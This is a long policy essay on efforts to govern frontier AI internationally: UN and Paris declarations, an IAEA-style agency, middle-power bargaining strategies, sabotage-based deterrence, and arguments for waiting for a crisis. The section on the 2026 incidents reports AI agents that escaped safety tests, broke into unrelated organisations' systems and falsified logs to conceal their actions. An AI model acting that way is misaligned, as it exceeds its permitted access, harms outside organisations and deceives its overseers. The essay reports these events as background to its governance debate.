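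Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was less alarmed. He wrote that his country wants to use AI to benefit its people but must guard against the risks, and that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. He also wanted governments to keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. Singapore is the only signatory in East or Southeast Asia. It trades heavily with both the United States and China, so common standards would probably suit it better than two competing sets.

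Canada's Mark Carney has talked more about independence. Speaking about building AI at home, he told reporters in October, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Leaders with such different motives can easily agree on a general text of 250 words, but they might disagree over a binding one, for instance about whether to spend a shared budget on inspectors or on computing power for poorer members.

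### The Indian argument against a duopoly

India did not sign, but an Indian newspaper, The Tribune, published one of the sharper arguments against a two-power deal. The opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) accepts that a channel between Washington and Beijing may prevent miscalculation, but warns that a dialogue about strategic stability could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone else.

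The argument is largely about who defines an AI incident. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. If American and Chinese officials write one first, other countries may have to accept it. If that definition covers incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, as Kyle Chan expects, the breach of the Australian portal might not qualify, and other states would inherit a reporting system that leaves out a kind of harm they have already suffered.

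The article therefore urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers do. It argues that India has some leverage because American and Chinese companies compete for its market. India has long held that AI governance must not lock in the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. The Call expressed the same concern, but New Delhi did not sign, apparently to keep its options open. India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and has not joined WAICO, China's organisation for AI cooperation. Staying out of the Call may be sensible diplomacy, but it makes the article's advice harder to follow, because the governments most willing to discuss thresholds with India are the ones that signed it.

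### Earlier promises

Governments have promised some of this before. At Bletchley Park in 2023, countries including the United States, China, India and Kenya agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to a UK government press release. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU committed to identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

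That summit, in February 2025, produced no thresholds. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign even this (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025)). The leaders who signed the Call therefore returned to a task that governments had set themselves 28 months earlier.

In September 2025, three research groups in Paris, Berkeley and elsewhere organised an appeal for "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that governments would prohibit. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wanted governments to agree on the prohibitions, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel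 Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They cited the international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

The organisers suggested some red lines but left the choice to governments. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the appeal for this. It found only one firm proposal, that an agreement should have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. Choosing the red lines is the hard part, since a state will resist a ban on something its own army or companies want. With less than a month to go, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

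The UN has made more progress on assessing the risks of AI than on making rules. A UN timeline traces its mandate for this work to the Global Digital Compact of 2024. In 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives every member state a place to discuss it, but neither can make binding rules. On the day the Call appeared, the panel warned in a brief that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

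Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both, and had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats the week before, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so the proposed institution will lose its most senior UN supporter unless his successor shares his view.

### A body modelled on the nuclear agency

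Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards, inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as cancer treatment. A similar AI body could set testing standards, check compliance and give poorer countries the expertise that the Call mentions.

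The IAEA model works less well for inspection. The agency mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency that gave those two countries the same exemption would miss most of what it needed to inspect. The IAEA's board can also refer a violation to the Security Council, but the United States and China can both veto action there.

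Judit Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, considers UN enforcement too weak for AI. She thinks an international body can carry out its mission effectively only if it controls some bottleneck. For example, ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, can make a website unreachable at its old address.

AI has no equally convenient bottleneck, so Bayer would create one in law. Other software usually reaches an AI model through an application programming interface (API). Her proposed Global AI Treaty Organisation would keep a register of the APIs used for advanced AI. Providers would sign a contract accepting basic standards, and anyone who broke it could lose access. Member states would handle enforcement.

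This could make it harder to misuse a commercial model, but it would do much less about a company that uses a dangerous model internally, or a published model that people run on their own hardware. Bayer acknowledges that a superintelligent system without a network connection could still act through people. Her register also controls only the use of models, so it could not enforce the kind of limit on training that MIRI wants.

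### The Paris Call

Macron convened some fifty participants, in person and by video, on 9 November. Six states signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed in September, when the list of states was longer. But ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

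The text is more specific than the Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. Evaluators would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and look for signs that humans could lose control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a common format. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders, and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

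Much of this would build on an existing network of government institutes that test advanced AI. The network includes the United States but not China. But the signatories did not fill the largest gaps. The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Objections and replies

Critics say that a universal forum is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch complains in Cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. One reply is to begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the difficult obligations to later protocols. Another is that some institutions have been set up fairly fast. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in 1957 with both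 superpowers as members. But even at that pace an AI agency would not open until 2030, and the long wait for thresholds since the Seoul summit supports the critics.

Different political values add to the delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes American internet policy as market-driven, European policy as rights-driven and Chinese policy as state-driven, and notes that these differences have made consensus difficult. To avoid this problem, Bayer proposes a treaty that would cover only catastrophes every state wants to avoid and would not mention human rights or constitutional principles. That might persuade China to join, but the EU, which she wants to lead the effort, would have to give up language it usually insists on. Even under a narrow treaty, states could disagree about methods. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris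 meeting, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

The absence of the United States and China is a more serious problem. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign in Paris either, and no Chinese developer signed. Supporters can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic signed although their government did not, so outsiders can influence how some American labs test their models. This reply works for testing and disclosure, which a company can accept on its own, but not for limits on training, where a lab that held back voluntarily would face the assurance problem.

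A universal forum may also produce weak text, since countries sign more readily when the obligations are light. The 2025 statement, which contained no thresholds, attracted 58 countries, while the more specific Paris Call attracted six. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the Paris Call's contents, but that even it had no "teeth" and that voluntary standards had not worked before.

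The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants governments to act without waiting for each other. In *Statement*, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), welcomed the appeals made at the UN in September but called for "practical solutions". He argued that every country should license AI systems before developers build them and again before release, and make companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable. He also wants to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and to deny market access to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

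Aguirre's measures are more concrete than anything in the Call, and a country could begin adopting them without a treaty. But Norway cannot halt a company's research in California. It could only shut the company out of a market of under six million people, which would probably hurt Norwegian users more than the company. The EU could make the same threat more effectively. The measures would therefore work best if many countries adopted them together, which common standards would make easier.

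### A rival or a second stage

Little in the Call conflicts with a US–China agreement. The signatories welcome "recently launched initiatives" on frontier risks and do not ask the two powers to stop talking. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also took part in the Paris meeting. The Tribune's article treats the US–China dialogue and a UN institution as complementary, since the dialogue could produce shared definitions and the institution could provide wider membership and reports that others can verify.

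How well this would work depends on what the two powers agree on first. An incident channel could add members quite easily, provided they could help revise the definition of an incident. Testing standards could even develop on both tracks at once, because the institutes already have a network and several middle powers have expertise to offer.

The two plans conflict more on limits to training. MIRI's draft reserves the main decisions for its two founders, while the signatories of the Call want an institution that UN members would design together. A government that joined the first arrangement hoping to turn it into the second would need Washington and Beijing to give up powers they already had. Other states therefore have good reason to ask for some terms at the start, such as fixed criteria for a seat and a date for renegotiating the rules, even if the two powers write most of the first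 text.

It is unclear whether either power would agree. Xi's "consensus-based" framework seems closer to the Call than to a two-country council, but China has not signed the Call. Trump dislikes global regulation, so he might prefer a forum outside the UN. One such forum is the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Britain will hold its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of its discussions.

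## The view that middle powers should bargain as a bloc or choose a side

A middle power that follows either of the previous views will spend the next few years waiting for an invitation from Washington and Beijing or for a new UN institution. Some writers think middle powers should not wait, because the countries that lead in AI may soon need much less from everyone else.

Their worry rests on the forecast in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* of what would happen if no international agreement stopped the race. Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. Either that country dominates all the others, or humans lose control of AI, or a country that sees itself losing starts a major war. Middle powers can hardly compete, and none of them can make a superpower stop. The forecast is much less certain if progress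 stalls before AI can automate research, although middle powers might still lose bargaining power as American and Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

Writers who share this worry disagree about the remedy. Some want a coalition strong enough to force a halt, others want middle powers to help the United States in exchange for benefits, and still others would rely on threats of sabotage.

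### A coalition to stop superintelligence

A companion proposal reverses MIRI's order. Middle powers would form a coalition first and bring in the superpowers later.

Members would begin by accepting limits on their own AI development and letting the others check that they comply. They could use the monitoring articles that Scher and colleagues drafted, since the proposal does not include a new inspection system. Most middle powers do little frontier training, so the limits would have little effect on them at first.

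The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, no government would have to sanction anyone, so an early signatory would not face American or Chinese anger almost alone. The population test is harder for rich countries. The EU, Japan and Britain together have about a quarter of world GDP but only about 8% of the population. The EU and India together would just pass both tests, so India matters far more to this plan than its place in the chip industry would suggest.

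Trade measures would come next. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider moved closer to superintelligence, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and then full economic isolation. Members would agree in advance which kind of research triggered which penalty, and they would all impose it at the same time so that the target could not retaliate against just one of them.

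The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the proposal cites as a precedent, restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify it in 1997, partly because they stood to lose exports if it didn't. But the US government had helped to write that treaty and was already destroying its chemical weapons, so the trade rules only had to help win a domestic debate over ratification. It would be much harder for similar rules to change the mind of a government that thought it was about to win the AI race.

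In the last step, members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could then claim a right to use force in self-defence. This would be hard to defend in law, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject pre-emptive strikes even against ordinary military threats.

Supporters hope matters would never get that far. Each new member would make it harder to stay outside, until one superpower saw that it could badly damage the other by joining. If China joined, for example, the United States would face an embargo by most of its trading partners. The proposal's drafters acknowledge that timing is its weak point. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. Sanctions would therefore work best several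 years before the danger was obvious, when governments are least willing to impose them.

### Vassal's Wager and the chance of staying neutral

The same writers call the usual alternative "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies with one superpower, hopes that it wins the race, and hopes that it then respects its ally's sovereignty. For this to work, the patron must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war on the way. It must also choose to leave its ally alone, because the ally could no longer do anything about it. Even if each of these four things had a 70% chance, independently of the others, all of them would happen only about 24% of the time. (The 70% is purely illustrative.)

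Chatham House describes a more comfortable alliance between the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The UAE was the first international partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme, and used its capital, energy and location to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data centre industry. Chatham House calls it a valued partner, "not a vassal state", which seems fair for now. But the wager concerns a later period, when the United States may not need Emirati money or electricity, and Trump's November remark about keeping data centres at home suggests the terms could worsen much sooner.

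*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that whether a state has to choose a side depends on what the superpowers are racing for. If both treat AI as a weapon, they will share their best models only with trusted partners. A middle power will then need a patron, and will have to show that it can guard those models and enforce export controls. If both treat AI more like oil, a country with enough revenue can buy from either. The hardest case for middle powers is a mixture, in which the United States restricts its models to protect a lead while China spreads cheaper ones to win allies and market share. A state that picked the cheaper supplier could then lose access to something its army needed.

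Events in 2026 look most like the mixture. In June, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. Meanwhile, Chinese developers offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that are not far behind the best and cost very little.

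### Helping the United States at a price

Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, accepts that American companies will probably build superintelligence first, and imagines the United States eventually producing about 99% of world GDP. Its plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU countries. Forethought argues that the United States is not certain to beat China and needs these countries' chips, machines and diplomatic support. It recommends that they help the United States and insist on being able to buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

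Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates economic value only when combined with factories, workers, suppliers and specialist knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain will go to their foreign customers. But this depends on human labour and know-how remaining scarce, which is doubtful once AI and robots can supply both.

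Forethought suggests that middle powers secure access to American AI by hosting data centres for the labs, buying large stakes in the companies, and adopting AI widely enough that cutting off their access would be expensive. If Washington refused, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China in return for Chinese AI, though Forethought admits that this is well outside what governments would now consider. Later, they might ask for kill switches on American data centres, so that allies could destroy the data centres if the United States took the chips and then withdrew access.

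The plan's second stage applies if the United States pulls ahead anyway. Middle powers would first demand a pause. If Washington would not agree, they would ask it to build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, and other countries would have less reason to sabotage its data centres or threaten war.

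Forethought itself raises the main objection, which is that a promise of this kind binds only if no later government can retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. The United States would therefore have to hand over military and political power to an AI permanently. Checking the promise would be harder still, because inspectors would have to judge whether the whole American state, with all its other AI systems, could overpower this one. Forethought compares this to predicting the winner of a civil war. It expects a gradual transfer of control at best. In the meantime, allies could ask to see the instructions that govern the AI models used by the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

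That smaller request seems much more realistic than the rest of the second stage. An ally can ask for it now and would learn something from a refusal.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, had published earlier that year with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect a superpower to threaten sabotage if a rival looks likely to turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Spies would watch the rival's progress. If warnings failed, hackers might corrupt its training runs, and the attacks could escalate to physical sabotage and finally to missile strikes on data centres and their power stations. The threat of these attacks would lead each side to hold back.

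The proposal is partly a prediction that such threats will arise anyway and partly a plan to make them less dangerous. Governments would build data centres far from cities, leave them somewhat exposed to attack and perhaps install off-switches under joint control. The two sides could then develop AI at a similar pace.

MAIM as designed gives middle powers almost nothing to do, but a more recent proposal would extend it to them. A new international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites, and a minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off a dangerous project. The low threshold would prevent the superpowers from protecting a project by agreeing to ignore it. In extreme cases, a state with suitable weapons could attack a site by itself. France and Britain would lead because they have nuclear weapons, and they would announce deliberately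 vague limits in advance to keep their responses flexible. The proposal's author is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

Critics doubt that even the two-power version would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that MAIM describes the strategic problem correctly, but finds its limits too unclear and too hard to monitor, and its threats not very credible. Satellites can see a nuclear launch, which is a single event, but a lab that finds a much better training method may not need a new building or more electricity, so its rival could miss the moment to act or attack over a false alarm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same objection, since the scheme depends on each country being able to follow the other's progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that the victim may not know who attacked it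 or be able to retaliate, and that sabotage might not delay a project for long.

Vague limits can still make a government cautious, and spies or disaffected employees may reveal more than satellites do. But these checks help mostly against large, slow projects, and much less if a small team can make the decisive advance in a few months.

The multi-state version has further problems. Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, so it could not threaten American data centres for long. Germany and Japan rely on American nuclear protection. France is more independent, but a nuclear threat would be a disproportionate response to a training run that is slightly too large, and the United States would probably not believe it.

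### What middle powers actually hold

All these plans assume that middle powers have something the superpowers need. The table gives rough estimates of how long the superpowers would take to replace it.

| Resource | Main holders outside the US and China | How soon a superpower could manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands (lithography machines), Germany (their optics), Japan (other tools and materials) | Perhaps a decade or more for the most advanced lithography, less for other tools |
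| Advanced chip manufacture | Taiwan, then South Korea | Four or five years per plant for the US with Taiwanese help, longer without it |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | A few years for the US, which has its own producer, Micron |
| Energy for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, Norway | Quickly, by building elsewhere at higher cost |
| Minerals | Australia, Canada, Chile and others | Several years for the US; China already refines most rare earths |
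| Capital | Gulf and Norwegian state funds, Japanese investors | Quickly for the largest US companies, less so for labs that make losses |
| Markets | The EU, Japan, India, Britain | No real substitute, but losing them hurts slowly |

ASML took about two decades to turn research on extreme-ultraviolet lithography into machines for mass production. A superpower that knows the method works would probably be quicker. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Even the coalition's supporters expect the superpowers to have domestic supply chains within a few years.

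The gap before then could still matter a great deal. An embargo that held for three years would deprive American labs of most of their new chips during what might be the decisive period. But the labs could keep running their existing data centres, so the embargo's effect depends on whether superintelligence needs far more computing power than exists today.

Suppliers also need the United States. Brookings notes that American rules on foreign products made with American technology already cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad, and ASML's machines contain American parts. If the Netherlands acted on the threat Forethought suggests and tried to sell ASML's best machines to China, Washington could probably stop ASML from making many of them. Refusing to sell to the United States would be simpler in principle, but each side could shut down the other's industry.

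Minerals give middle powers less leverage than the amount they mine suggests. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, including much of what other countries mine, so China is the main country that can threaten to cut off supply. Energy gives middle powers even less leverage if American companies have to build their data centers in the United States, since Gulf governments can't cut off the power there.

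Middle powers have far less capital to invest in AI than the largest American technology companies. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing sites, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion or more from private investors. Together, these sums would equal about 5% of the five companies' expected spending this year. Japan's most ambitious project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it will depend on American export policy too.

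Their markets may be the most useful leverage middle powers have, partly because they can use them without starting an embargo. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool their public purchasing of AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the software as well as its price. This would give them a real alternative if Washington cut off access. Even this plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national funds amount to tens of billions. They would also face severe competition from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

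Brookings advises against using chip supplies as a weapon, since that would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Its position conflicts with those of both the coalition and Forethought, and is probably closest to what Tokyo, Seoul and Brussels would currently agree to.

### Retaliation, divided interests and short timelines

Brookings expects that even its modest industrial plan could lead the United States to retaliate by attaching conditions to chip exports, restricting what foreign customers may do on American cloud services, imposing tariffs on semiconductors or using its security alliances to discourage governments from taking part. A coalition that embargoed American AI would face much harsher retaliation.

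The United States could also deal with members one at a time, for example by offering Japan an exemption if it left. The coalition's designers accept that their first version did not address this and suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold a coalition together once it existed. But a government that foresaw American pressure would hesitate to join a coalition that would also punish it for leaving.

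There is already some evidence of pressure against separate blocs. The American-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, described by Brookings, which says that members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target seems to be China's WAICO, since Kazakhstan has joined both. But the letter does not name China, and its wording could cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it.

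Middle powers also want different things. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and European governments still compete over where to put data centres and whose companies should benefit. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with different powers on different issues and act as go-betweens for competing sets of rules. This is sensible for each of them, but it makes an automatic embargo very hard to arrange, because a government that values its freedom to choose will not want to promise sanctions years in advance.

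Security needs also divide the middle powers. Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories the coalition would most need, rely on American protection against dangerous neighbours, and the Netherlands depends on NATO. Brazil and Indonesia could defy Washington more easily, but they have much less to withhold. These differences seem a bigger obstacle to bargaining as a bloc than a shortage of leverage.

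A coalition might form in time if governments became frightened enough. The European Coal and Steel Community, which the multi-state deterrence proposal uses as a model, went from a French announcement in May 1950 to a treaty in force in July 1952. At that speed, a coalition announced now would begin work in early 2029. But the Community had six members, US support and no superpower to coerce. If AI starts to do most AI research before 2029, the coalition may begin too late for trade measures to work. If that doesn't happen until the late 2030s, the superpowers will have had time to replace many of their suppliers.

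CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* raises a broader doubt about whether strength in one part of the AI industry can give a middle power much independence, especially if the best models help build their successors. Forethought sees this as a reason to start bargaining early, because allies lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. Forethought also concedes that alerting governments to superintelligence could make them race harder to build it, so that it arrives sooner.

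### What the strategies imply for a US–China treaty

A government that joined the coalition would have good reason to accept a US–China halt, because the coalition's sanctions are meant to produce one. It might dislike a council that only the two powers controlled, but a verified halt would remove the danger it feared most. If the two countries agreed only to an incident channel or shared testing standards, the government would have no reason to stop pressing them, because both would still be free to build superintelligence. The coalition might also unite Washington and Beijing against it, since both would want to break up a bloc that was sanctioning them.

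Forethought's strategy is harder to reconcile with a treaty because it depends on rivalry between the United States and China. That rivalry lets allies offer Washington help against China and threaten to take their chips to Beijing. If the two powers settle their differences, the offer and the threat lose much of their value. A state following this strategy should therefore ask for access to AI, and some say in how the two powers may use it against others, before they finish the treaty's text. It could welcome a halt to AI development, which would stop it from falling further behind. It should resist a deal that held everyone else back while the United States and China continued at a matched pace, because it would then have to deal with both of them without an alternative supplier.

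A government that had already made the Vassal's Wager would probably sign whatever its patron signed. That would help a treaty through its first years, but the government's support would last only as long as its patron's.

For supporters of MAIM, inspections matter more than how many countries sign. Verified limits on training would let each side see what the other was doing, which their scheme most lacks, and the threat of sabotage could then help enforce the treaty. Middle powers that wanted a share in this deterrence would also need the inspectors' findings, which MIRI's draft does not promise them, so they would have a strong reason to hold out for access even if they accepted every limit on training.

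## The view that no binding treaty is attainable or desirable now

Middle powers can hold out for better terms only if someone offers them a treaty, and many specialists doubt anyone will soon. Some of these specialists would welcome binding limits on AI but think the main governments could not agree on any now. The Trump administration, among others, thinks a global treaty would do harm, and some campaigners think it would distract from measures governments could take immediately.

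A government that thinks a treaty is impossible for now might still draft one for later, but it would try to prevent a treaty it thought harmful.

### Why the main governments will not agree

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), attributes the deadlock to incentives rather than badly designed summits. Washington can already regulate its own companies, so it gains little from an international agreement that restrains them. Beijing cannot accept inspections that would reveal its models' parameters and training methods to outsiders. Middle powers mostly want access to AI and economic growth, and their interest in strict rules has faded as they have fallen further behind.

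Even a willing government would struggle to check what companies do. Regulators rely heavily on the companies' own tests and reports, so governments find it hard to agree even on how dangerous the models are. Their budgets are also far smaller. The EU allocated about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its safety institute £100 million for two years, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since an inspector does not need to spend as much as the company it inspects.

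Parts of the paper dated quickly. In March it described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers and US–China talks as stalled by rivalry. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue, and by September world leaders were signing appeals about frontier models. But the paper had allowed for limited coordination in narrow areas, and the incentives against binding limits have changed much less than the attention leaders give to AI.

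Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay written before the 2026 incidents, that the leading countries do not want what any international agreement on AI could offer, so reformers are wrong to look for a design that would satisfy everyone. The United States wants manufacturing, military bases and help with export controls from its allies, but hardly anything on AI regulation. The allies need American chips and models, so they would hesitate to join a scheme that Washington disliked, especially a Chinese one. If they proposed their own, the United States and China might both see it as a ploy to catch up.

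His point about American incentives holds for most harms from AI, which Congress or the states could address themselves, but it is weaker for the race to superintelligence. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies could soon catch up, so Washington would need Beijing's restraint and could not get it through domestic law. American leaders' interest in a deal with China therefore depends on how much they fear superintelligence, and that fear could change faster than most national interests do.

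Leicht also worries that negotiations take years, during which governments are likely to revise their view of AI several times. Officials drafted the EU's AI Act as technical market regulation, but once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government reopened the compromises and the act almost failed. He also cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. Neither India nor the EU fought hard over its tier, which he takes as evidence that their diplomats had not grasped what was at stake. They would probably fight over such a ranking now, which supports his point that a deal made this year may not suit anyone next year.

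Chris McGuire thinks the September summit may have come close to the limit of what the current relationship allows, because the AI race is so close. He told a panel, VOA reported, that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. His judgement looks about right so far. The Shenzhen meeting in November was an early test of it. The understanding about military AI went slightly beyond September's results, but Bessent said it had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China's foreign and commerce ministries had also just objected to new American restrictions on remote access to chips, Global Times reported. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that the two sides may prefer to build trust on easier subjects, such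 as farm trade.

### Waiting for a crisis

Leicht and the Chatham House paper both predict that serious international rules will come, if at all, after something has gone badly wrong. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for deep cuts, but Leicht argues that the naval race continued for years after the First World War and ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

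He lists several events that could have a similar effect, such as AI-assisted attacks with pathogens, the spread of dangerous models to rogue groups, or an AI race that becomes too expensive for its leaders. Heads of government would then settle narrow deals in a hurry. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had Chinese and Russian support. He admits that the agreement did not last, and warns that settlements made in anger can be disastrous, as the Treaty of Versailles was.

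Wilkinson and colleagues compare earlier shocks to see why some produced lasting rules. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and understood how the panic was spreading. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, created the Financial Stability Board and agreed tougher capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. But poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules. A middle power that waits for an AI crisis without preparing could also have little say in the rules that follow.

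The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it by registering a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but few new international rules followed because no international body had the job of making them.

COVID-19 did far more damage than the financial crisis but led to less international cooperation. More than seven million people died by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and distrusted one another's experts. The Pandemic Agreement they later adopted leaves important commitments, including those on fair access to vaccines, vague or non-binding.

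The paper concludes that lasting rules are most likely when a shock hurts all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist and somebody has the authority to act quickly. It therefore recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties, agreeing on scope, language and main obligations now and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and funding, until a crisis makes them willing to settle them. For example, an American-led text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The paper also recommends that AI safety institutes have formal emergency powers, and that companies and governments test ways of shutting a model down in advance.

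Leicht wants the drafts to be short and modular, so that exhausted leaders at a crisis summit could adopt one part without the rest. MIRI's current draft would be hard to adopt in parts, because its training ceiling depends on its controls on chips and research. However, a register of large computing clusters could be adopted on its own and would be useful after almost any kind of AI disaster.

Waiting for a disaster to build support for a treaty works only if governments can still negotiate afterwards. They can after a cyberattack or even a pandemic, but if the first great disaster is the loss of control over a superintelligent system, there may be nobody left in a position to negotiate. Waiting is therefore more reasonable for someone who mainly fears misuse than for someone who, like MIRI, fears loss of control.

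### What followed the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 were a small test of the crisis argument. From July onwards, the public learned of several cases in which AI agents had broken into the computer systems of organisations that had nothing to do with them, some after escaping from safety tests. In the best-known case the agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done. Over the next four months:

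- OpenAI paused part of its model training in August and again in September.
- Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- The United States and China announced their incident channel.
- Leading American companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump.
- Six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call.

No government accepted a binding international limit on what its companies could train or release.

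The table sets these incidents beside the three main Chatham House cases. The last row is a rough judgement.

| Shock | Harm to the major powers | Agreement on the cause | Institutions ready to act | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Severe and simultaneous | High | Central banks, finance ministries, G20 | Financial Stability Board, Basel III |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Widespread but brief | High, since experts knew the software flaw | National cyber agencies only | Clearer norms, few new rules |
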